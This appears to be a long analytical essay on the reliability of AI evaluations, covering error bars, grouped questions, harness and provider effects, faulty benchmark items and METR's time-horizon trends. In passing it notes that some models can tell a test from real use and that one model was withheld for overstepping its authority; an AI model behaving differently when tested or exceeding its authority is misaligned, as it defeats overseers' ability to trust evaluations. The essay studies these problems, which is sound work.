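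The institutions behind this work are weaker than the list of publications suggests. The US centre that tests advanced models, now called CAISSI, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The uplift draft appeared two weeks later, so the centre still produces guidance on method, but this does not replace published findings about particular models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models. Car-safety regulators, by contrast, could order recalls, and Weidinger and colleagues cite the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who credited much of the fall in deaths to enforcement.

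### More precise about the wrong thing

Improving instruments first risks measuring the wrong thing more precisely. Regnault's test can't rule this out, because air thermometers that were all wrong in the same way would still have agreed. Chang gives an example from the measurement of very high temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had based a scale on the shrinkage of clay, and his critics preferred other methods. NYU's notes quote Chang's verdict that these methods were no better established than Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was "their agreement with each other".

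In AI the danger is greater because testers choose what is easy to score. The network warns in its guide that automated grading can push testers towards whatever a machine can mark and away from the construct they want to measure. For example, a test of honesty might reward a model for admitting uncertainty because software can easily detect phrases such as "I'm not sure". Testers could make that score highly repeatable across laboratories, but a model that hedged every answer would still do very well. The network recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample, which would expose a faulty grader but not a faulty definition of honesty that the human graders also used.

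Another objection is that the constructs AI researchers try to measure, such as reasoning, may not resemble temperature. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* compares Chang's history with efforts to measure quality of life, and finds that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not of quality of life. Regnault could assume that his apparatus had one temperature, but a model may reason well about chess and badly about a rota. Two careful definitions of reasoning may rank models differently without either being mistaken.

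This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to measure reasoning or intelligence with a single number. It matters less for the narrow constructs that Wallach's method tends to produce, such as overstepping instructions in office tasks, though scores for these constructs support only narrow claims.

A century and a half passed between Halley's complaint and Regnault's results, and water did not change while people learned to measure it. AI models change within months, and developers train them with the tests in mind. Testers can still improve their methods if they carry over what they learned from each round to the next, as car regulators did with new models every year. But a developer that has to decide on a deployment this month has to rely on the tests available now.

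### Compass and certificate

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, starts with the decision that a measurement is meant to support. *Compass and certificate* describes a familiar disagreement in which a policy researcher calls benchmarks broken and a machine-learning researcher replies that they have driven years of progress. Koyejo thinks both are right because they have different uses in mind. A benchmark works as a compass if it points researchers towards better models, even when its scores are too high. It works as a certificate only if a given score justifies trusting a system.

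The philosopher Michael Scriven drew a similar distinction in 1967, in writing about how to judge school curricula. Formative evaluation takes place during development and helps people improve what they are making. Summative evaluation takes place at the end and judges whether it works. Robert Stake, another specialist in evaluation, later compared formative evaluation to a cook tasting soup and summative evaluation to the guests tasting it. A rough impression is enough for the cook, who can still add salt.

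Koyejo separates two things that people often run together, namely who acts on a score and whether they read it as a direction or a level. The combinations look like this:

| | Read as a direction | Read as a level |
|---|---|---|
| **The team building the model** | Is this version better than the last one? | Does it clear our own bar for release? |
| **Someone outside the team** | Which of these products is better? | Is this product safe enough to allow? |

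Problems arise when people use a measurement made for one purpose for another without new evidence. A developer might track a biology benchmark during training to see whether the model is improving, which only requires knowing whether the score is rising. If the developer later cites the same benchmark to show that the model is too weak to help an attacker, it needs evidence that a model with that score is too weak, which tracking improvement didn't provide.

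Beyond the difference between relative and absolute use, Koyejo argues that the purpose of a decision sets the standard of evidence, partly because different people bear the consequences of error. A team that misreads a score during development usually wastes its own training run, whereas a mistaken release usually harms outsiders. A company can try software and change its mind, but a regulator often has to rely on evidence gathered in advance, while developers tune their systems to whatever rule it writes.

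*More than Marketing?* (Hardy et al., 2025) supports part of this account with interviews of 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Interviewees in academia, product development and policy treated benchmarks as a signal of how models compare. Academics generally found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress. People in product and policy roles often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, even those their own organisation had built for a specific task, because the benchmarks' goals were unclear or did not reflect real use.

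Nineteen interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and they record what people believed, not whether their decisions turned out well. The study is also not independent support for Koyejo, who co-wrote it. The finding about in-house benchmarks is the most informative, because tests built for the job should have solved the problem if it were only that public tests are too general.

Parts of the network now hold a similar position. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French member institute's advice that testers with limited resources should first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A test is not evidence for releasing a model if the company would release it whatever the test showed.

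### Whether tests alone can be enough

Some researchers take the stricter position that no set of tests is enough for the most dangerous decisions. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They accept that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of ability, and that testers who try hard enough can assess some misuse risks. But they argue that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, reliably forecast what future models will do, or robustly assess the risks from systems that act on their own. They conclude that tests should not be the main means of keeping AI safe.

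The argument about upper limits is the strongest, because a later user may find a better prompt or tool than the testers did. A reader of Apollo Research's essay also made this argument. Evaluators still describe a similar problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are very informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to a system of many agents adds more sources of variation.

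This matters much more for decisions to release a model than for decisions to withhold one. No number of clean runs can prove that a model will stay within its authority, but one convincing demonstration that it won't is enough to justify withholding it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

How much a test that finds no problem should reassure us also depends on how close the model is to being dangerous. It takes little argument to show that a spam filter can't design a virus, because no plausible change of prompt would give it that ability. But when a model scores near the level of human experts, a modest improvement in prompting could make it dangerous, so finding no problem is only weak reassurance. Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is therefore most persuasive for the strongest models. Developers of those models also need other evidence, such as tests of their safeguards and limits on who can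 use the system, which is the idea behind a safety case.

### Whether separate decisions can share a standard

If every decision needs its own evidence, the evidence may never produce shared standards. Weidinger and colleagues say that case-by-case approaches "rarely scale", and cost is one reason. In 2022, a single run of HELM, a broad set of language-model tests from Stanford, covered 30 models. It cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small hospital might not be able to repeat such work for each product it considers.

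A hundred hospitals that each design their own test also learn little from one another. If one reports 94% and another 88%, nobody can tell whether the software did worse at the second hospital or the second test was harder. And when developers choose the question, they may choose one they know they can answer. Koyejo accepts much of this for regulators, who need comparable evidence that outsiders can challenge.

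Medicine has a workable compromise. Regulators approve a drug for a stated use and do not accept evidence that it treats one disease as proof that it treats another. But they apply common rules to the trials, so a company cannot invent an easier kind of proof. NIST attempts something similar for AI in its August draft, which standardises the four stages of designing an assessment but leaves the content to each organisation. It is unknown whether the results will be comparable, because two organisations could follow the same stages and still choose tests of very different difficulty.

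The two views are compatible on this point, and Koyejo is also a co-author of Weidinger and colleagues' paper. Better instruments give separate decisions a common basis, and a stated decision shows instrument makers what they have to measure. The remaining disagreement is about where to focus effort first and whether any of this will be good enough for the most dangerous systems.

### The questions that divide the views

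Behind the argument over maturity are five narrower questions, on which researchers can collect evidence.

1. **How large is the error in a single score?** Defenders of benchmarks have less reason to worry about this than anyone comparing a score with a safety threshold.
2. **How large is the error in a trend?** A claim that AI is improving faster depends on the scale as well as the scores. While a mercury thermometer rose in four equal steps of 25 degrees, the water thermometer rose by 5, 21, 31 and 43, so steady warming would have looked like acceleration.
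3. **Do scores measure the ability they name, and predict results in use?** Critics who want a theory first doubt that anyone can know this without one. Those who would improve measurement first think that repeated comparison with real use can show it.
4. **Do models behave the same when tested?** A kettle boils at the same temperature whether or not anyone is measuring it, but some AI models can distinguish a test from real use.
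5. **How much evidence is enough when a mistake could do serious harm?** Barnett and Thiergart think tests can never be enough by themselves, while companies already release models partly on the strength of them.

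## How uncertain a single benchmark score is

A benchmark score can be wrong because of chance, the way testers ran the test, or faults in the questions. Researchers understand chance error best, and published error bars usually measure only that, but on several well-known benchmarks it is the smallest of the three.

### The error from chance

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. A model that answers 77% of them correctly would probably score a little higher or lower on another 198 questions of the same kind, because the new set would happen to include more or fewer questions it can answer. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation.

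To derive it, treat each answer as a draw that comes up right with probability p. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the average is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance of a single answer, meaning its average squared distance from p, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the questions are independent, the variances of n answers add up to np(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives

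standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.77 and n = 198, the standard error is 0.030, or 3 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of the score give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 83%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

Suppose a second model scores 80%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(3.0² + 2.8²), or 4.1 points. The 3-point gap would then have a margin of error of 8 points either way, so the second model could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points worse to 11 points better.

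Usually both models answer the same questions, and a tester can use this. A hard question lowers both scores, so its effect cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. The results might look like this:

| | First model right | First model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Second model right** | 137 | 21 |
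| **Second model wrong** | 15 | 25 |

The models disagree on 36 questions, and the second wins 21 of them to the first's 15. The standard error of the gap is now

√( (36/198 − (6/198)²) / 198 ) = 3.0 points

The interval is narrower, from 3 points worse to 9 points better, but it still leaves unclear which model is better. If the models had differed on only six questions and the second had answered all six correctly, the gap would still be 3 points, but its standard error would be 1.2 and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

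The first of these cases is typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired error in the gap between two models' scores was about as large as one model's own standard error. Paired errors are hard to show on a leaderboard because each applies to a specific pair of models, and a list has room for only one error bar beside each name.

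### Repeated runs

Wang distinguishes prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, the error from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

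Repeated runs help more when two models answer the same questions, because pairing their results already removes much of the data noise. Wang calculates the effect for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Without pairing, a gap must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Prediction noise was usually the larger part of the paired error in Wang's data, so extra runs are often the most efficient way to make a comparison more precise.

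Running the same questions five times and reporting the spread of the scores can mislead, because the spread includes prediction noise but leaves out data noise. Wang finds this mistake in leading benchmarks.

Miller also estimates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap between two models four times out of five, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. He makes an arithmetic slip, using a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models when the correlation of 0.5 he assumes implies 1/12. The corrected figure is about 730 questions, and GPQA-Diamond has little more than a quarter of that number. The calculation also assumes no prediction noise.

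### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that questions are independent, but often they are not. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, consists of the same 250 problems in ten languages, or 2,500 questions in total. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the 2,500 answers carry much less information than answers to 2,500 independent questions would.

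Survey statisticians have a standard correction. If each group contains m questions, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group, the true standard error is larger than the usual one by a factor of

√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

The factor is 1 when ρ is 0, so grouping has no effect, and when ρ is 1 each group counts as a single question. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a factor of 1.9 for MGSM, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. The factor was 3 for DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.1 for another reading test, so testers have to calculate it for each benchmark.

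*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems, generated from templates by changing the names and numbers. When each problem came from a different template, scores typically varied by 2.7 points from one set to another. When ten templates supplied ten problems each, they varied by 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals were 13 to 14 points wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. A reader who knows only the score and the number of questions cannot tell which case applies.

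Miller's correction estimates ρ from the test results themselves, which works poorly when there are few groups. Qiu tried a similar method on 40 tasks from two software projects in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. Taking ρ from earlier tests of other systems worked much better. Using ten past submissions, Qiu could predict the extra error for a typical new one to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. Individual systems varied a good deal around that prediction.

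### When the usual formula fails

The interval of two standard errors either side of a score is based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many AI tests are too small to justify using it.

The formula's failure is easiest to see when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If a model answers 1 out of 10 correctly, the interval is −9% to 29%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every true accuracy as equally likely. The Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for the first model and 2% to 40% for the second. By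 the same calculation, a model that misbehaves in none of 20 trials might still misbehave up to 16% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods on simulated tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller tests. Only a Bayesian method that allowed for groups did well on small tests with grouped questions. The comparison somewhat favours that method, because the simulated data came from the same kind of statistical model that it assumes. When they changed the assumptions, the Bayesian method still generally did no worse than the usual formula.

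This matters for specialised tests with a few dozen tasks, but not much for a score of 77% on 198 questions, where the Wilson interval is 71% to 82%. Small specialised tests are becoming more common because expert questions are expensive to write, and they include many of the tests that developers use to look for dangerous abilities.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

Some intervals describe how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and others how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Testers often fail to say which they mean. NIST's February 2026 report on this problem, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

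The difference can be large. Suppose a model averages 77% over ten runs of GPQA-Diamond. The variance of a single answer is then 0.177. Suppose 0.100 of this comes from some questions being harder than others, and 0.077 from the model answering the same question inconsistently.

| | Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | √( 0.077 / (198 × 10) ) | 0.6 points | 76% to 78% |
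| Generalized accuracy | √( (0.100 + 0.077/10) / 198 ) | 2.3 points | 72% to 82% |

Benchmark accuracy is defined on a fixed set of questions, so error in measuring it comes only from the model's inconsistency, and enough runs would remove almost all of it. Estimates of generalized accuracy also have error from the choice of questions, which more runs cannot remove.

NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, shows how this affects real results. The usual method estimates error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n. This greatly overstates the error in benchmark accuracy because it includes the chance involved in choosing questions. The estimate is valid for generalized accuracy, though repeated runs can make it more precise. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so nobody could say with confidence that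 the model that did better on those 198 questions would also do better on others.

Keller and colleagues propose a further method, the generalized linear mixed model, which is well established in other fields. In its simplest form it is

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a − d

where P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 1.2 has a 77% chance on a question of average difficulty, for which d is 0. Its chance falls to 31% on a question with a difficulty of 2, and rises to 96% on one with a difficulty of −2. The method is "mixed" because it estimates each model's ability as a fixed number but treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. Averaging P over that whole population, and not just over the questions in the benchmark, gives the generalized accuracy.

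Keller and colleagues fitted such models to results from 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, but the intervals were narrower than those from either the usual method or repeated runs alone. Fitting all the language models together helps narrow the intervals because each language model's answers help estimate how difficult the questions are.

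The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The methods that produce them treat the questions as a fair sample from the wider population. They usually also assume that question difficulties follow a bell curve, and that a model's repeated answers to a question are independent given that question's difficulty. The simplest version assumes that the same questions are hard for every AI model. If a benchmark consisted of easy questions and a block of impossible ones, a bell curve would fit badly and the interval could be wrong. NIST accepts that its method assumes more than simple averaging does, but notes that testers can check some of the assumptions against the data and may find faults in the benchmark in the process.

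On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty of a question had little to do with how hard its writer had said it was. On another benchmark, the models averaged about 83% on both a set of table-reading problems and a set of logic problems, but a user who asked the same problem again would be more likely to get a different answer if it was a logic problem.

The fair-sample assumption is the weakest part of the approach, because benchmarks are seldom random samples of the work people do. Generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond applies to other questions that the same writers might have produced by the same process, and those are very different from a working chemist's requests.

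### Prompts, harnesses and providers

All these calculations treat the test procedure as fixed, but testers run the same benchmark in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, compared four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond. Each worded the instructions differently, and they used different default settings for temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

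Epoch AI then ran one open model, gpt-oss, under various prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI reported that with only 198 questions these differences were not statistically significant, and that scores varied over a similar range even when nothing in the set-up changed. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that prompts matter for modern reasoning models on a simple test like this one. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless attributed the variation to the configuration. Reassuringly, Epoch AI's earlier comparison found that most developers' own GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 closely matched its independent results.

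Harnesses have a much larger effect when a model has to carry out a task with tools. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from late 2025, by up to 15. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a score of 65% has a standard error of about 2 points, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a 15-point difference.

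The best harness depends on how the score will be used. A common harness makes it easier to compare two models, though it may suit one better than the other. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs the best harness available for that model. This especially matters when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a poor harness makes any model look safer.

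The largest differences came from the providers that host open models and run them for customers. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same models through different providers. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the model had finished. To expose these problems, Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. It normally makes sure such errors are gone before it publishes a score.

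A score below 40% is therefore invalid for comparing models, but a company that planned to use GLM-4.6 through one of those providers should take it seriously, because its staff would get the same empty and unfinished answers.

Other faults are harder to notice. Amazon's service received the wrong setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed equally well at the low, medium and high levels. When OpenAI tested two of its 2025 models, it could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model that solved 330 tasks would score 69% if testers ignored the missing 23 and 66% if they counted them as failures, a difference larger than the standard error.

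### Faulty questions

Even a perfectly run test gives wrong results if the answer key is wrong. In 2026, reviews of three prominent benchmarks found faults in a large share of their questions, but the reviewers examined different things, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Benchmark | What the reviewers examined | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults |
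| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks by automated filter, then a close review of the 286 it flagged | 27.4% of the 731 by one review, 34.1% by another |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 mathematics problems, with AI assistance and then human review | Errors addressed in 42% |

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, or about 82 tasks. The audit covered tasks that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find faults, so the figure does not mean that most of the benchmark is faulty. The faulty tasks found make up 16% of the full 500, and nobody reviewed the other 362 in the same way. Most of the faults made correct solutions fail. In one task, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned.

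When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents examined each of the 286 tasks flagged by a filter, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 of them broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. Part of the difference came from tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review looked closely at tasks the filter had not flagged, so both counts may be too low.

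"Broken" does not mean "impossible". The best reported score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It might have guessed an unstated requirement, met it in training, or benefited from a weak test. Without the results for each task, outsiders cannot tell how well it did on the sound ones:

- If it passed all 200 broken tasks, it passed 387 of the 531 sound ones, or 73%.
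- If it passed all 531 sound tasks, it passed 56 of the broken ones, and its score on sound tasks was 100%.

Given the published score, the score on the tasks that worked could therefore be anywhere from 73% to 100%. But the standard error for 731 tasks gives a margin of only 3 points either way.

The FrontierMath figure covers a wider range of faults. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark with support from OpenAI, announced in May that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that by June, errors had been found in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

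Scores rose after the correction, but the order of the models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements. This fits Hardt's view that rankings hold up better than scores. But an error on a small test can affect models unequally. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January the grading program was found to have rejected correct solutions to a problem in the hardest tier. Five versions of OpenAI's models had solved it. The tier then had 50 problems, so each of those models had lost about 2 points, while competitors' models had lost nothing.

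### Why more questions are not enough

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces only the error from chance. Suppose a model would answer 77% of questions correctly in a good harness, but a tester uses a poor one that lowers its score by 5 points. The score will be near 72%, however long the test is.

| Number of questions | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 3.2 points | 66% to 78% |
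| 2,000 | 1.0 points | 70% to 74% |
| 20,000 | 0.3 points | 71.4% to 72.6% |

Only the shortest test has an interval that includes 77%. The longer tests have narrower intervals around the wrong value, so a reader who judged them by their error bars would trust the longest one most. Adding new questions also doesn't reduce the error from faulty questions if the same people write them in the same way and make mistakes at the same rate.

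These errors have different remedies. Testers can run a model in several harnesses and report the range of scores, much as they report the spread of repeated runs. Before they score the answers, they can check how many requests failed. Reviewers need to check for faulty questions, and OpenAI's audits suggest that AI models now make this work much cheaper. Laboratories that use different harnesses can compare their results, since a high Birge ratio would show that their stated errors were too small.

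### Releasing results question by question

Most benchmark scores still appear without any estimate of uncertainty. Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer benchmarks, and Bowyer and colleagues found a year later that published results rarely quantified uncertainty. Neither counted how often scores lack such estimates, though The Decoder mentions a survey of 445 benchmark papers that found flaws in the definitions, choice of tasks or statistics of nearly all of them. Published error bars can also be wrong. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an early exception that included them, but Miller thinks they were too narrow on reading tests, because they ignored the grouping of questions, and too wide on tests that gave partial credit.

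Readers could calculate better error bars if testers released the result for every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should become normal practice. The paper points out that every benchmark run already produces this data, but testers usually discard it once they have the average. To show that sharing it is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a public repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. It records the scores, the exact input each model received and the test settings.

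With such records, anyone can compare two models question by question, even if different laboratories tested them, provided the set-ups were similar enough. They can calculate how much grouped questions increase the error, as Qiu did with public results from SWE-bench Verified. They can also look for questions that weak models get right and strong models get wrong, since the answer key for these may well be wrong. When a question turns out to be faulty, they can recalculate old scores without running the models again. Epoch AI did this in January for the problem that its grading program had marked wrongly.

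The main objection is contamination, which is also why NIST hides the test data in its new evaluation programme. But a tester can number the questions and publish which ones each model got right without releasing their text. Others can then compare models in pairs and, if the tester also labels each group of questions, correct for clustering. Finding errors in a question does require its text. FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors in 42% of them before Epoch AI did.

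## How uncertain a claim of progress is

A statement such as "AI doubles its abilities every four months" combines a scale, a score for each model on that scale, and a line fitted to the scores over time. Errors in individual scores carry over into the claim, and the scale and the line add their own. The best-known claim of this kind comes from METR, one of the organisations that tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR publishes its data and corrections, so outsiders can check each step.

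### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and scores on their replacements are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this leaves no common measure for plotting a long-term trend. METR addressed this by placing tasks from three benchmarks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. These times range from about a second to more than 20 hours.

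METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. **Time people.** Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need 2 hours and 8 hours, the task's length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.
2. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure.
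3. **Fit a curve.** METR assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, following a logistic curve.
4. **Fit a line.** METR plots the best models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale. The slope of a straight line through them gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated h at about 12 hours. Its results imply a β of roughly 0.6. With those values, the curve gives the model a 98% chance on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours.

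The horizon measures how hard a task is, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean the model works alone for 12 hours. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

### One model's horizon under different analyses

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its existing tasks and attempts and refitting the curve to each sample. The upper limit is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures to show where its ability ends. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, thought many people overstated the precision of these measurements.

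The interval takes the shape of the curve and the lengths of the tasks as given. In March, METR (2026) explained a mistake in the fitting. The procedure had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR then tried other defensible choices to see how much they mattered:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
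|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | down to about 8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Adjust for those errors and leave out public tasks | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, the horizon fell even though METR credited the model with more successes. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. Removing those failures can therefore shorten the horizon. The drop from leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that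 the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can change the result.

Every figure in the table lies within the 5-to-66-hour interval. But all the alternatives are below 12 hours, so the headline figure is probably too high. A reader could not tell this from the interval, which extends much further above the headline figure than below it. METR still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

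### Whether human time is a good scale

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks. Of the 31 that take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. It later found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task listed at 8 hours might take anywhere from 2 to 32 hours. The longest listed times are probably too high, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up at the top of the list.

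In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If the testers were twice as slow as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would still be right. If they were too slow only on the longest tasks, the error would inflate the horizons of recent models, the only ones that can complete such tasks, and make progress look faster than it was.

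Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) questions whether human time is a sensible measure of difficulty. One task, a program for matching payments across currencies and time zones, is rated at 23 hours and 37 minutes, but a task that takes a person a long time may not be equally hard for a machine.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, have since tested this with METR's own data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They estimated how difficult each task was for 26 AI systems and compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This uneven scale can make steady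 progress look like acceleration, as the water thermometer did with steady warming.

This could make recent progress look faster than it was, because the leading models of early 2024 had horizons in the flat stretch. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes nine months later. Both horizons are beyond the flat stretch, and the increase between them is equivalent to doubling about every 113 days. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence, but they suggest that the flat stretch does not explain most of the speed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

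### Which trend to extend

When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

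To extend a trend, multiply today's horizon by 2 raised to the number of days ahead divided by the doubling time. Starting from 12 hours, METR's three trends give very different results:

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours | 160 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours | 570 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days (88.6 before rounding) | 209 hours | 3,600 hours |

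After one year, the slowest trend reaches tasks that take a person about a working week, and the fastest reaches tasks that take more than five weeks. After two years, the fastest trend reaches tasks that take almost two working years. The one-year forecasts differ by a factor of 4.8, which is more than the ratio between the upper and lower ends of the interval for GPT-5 or Opus 4.5. That ratio is larger than 4.8 for Opus 4.6, but the slowest and fastest forecasts differ by even more after about 20 months.

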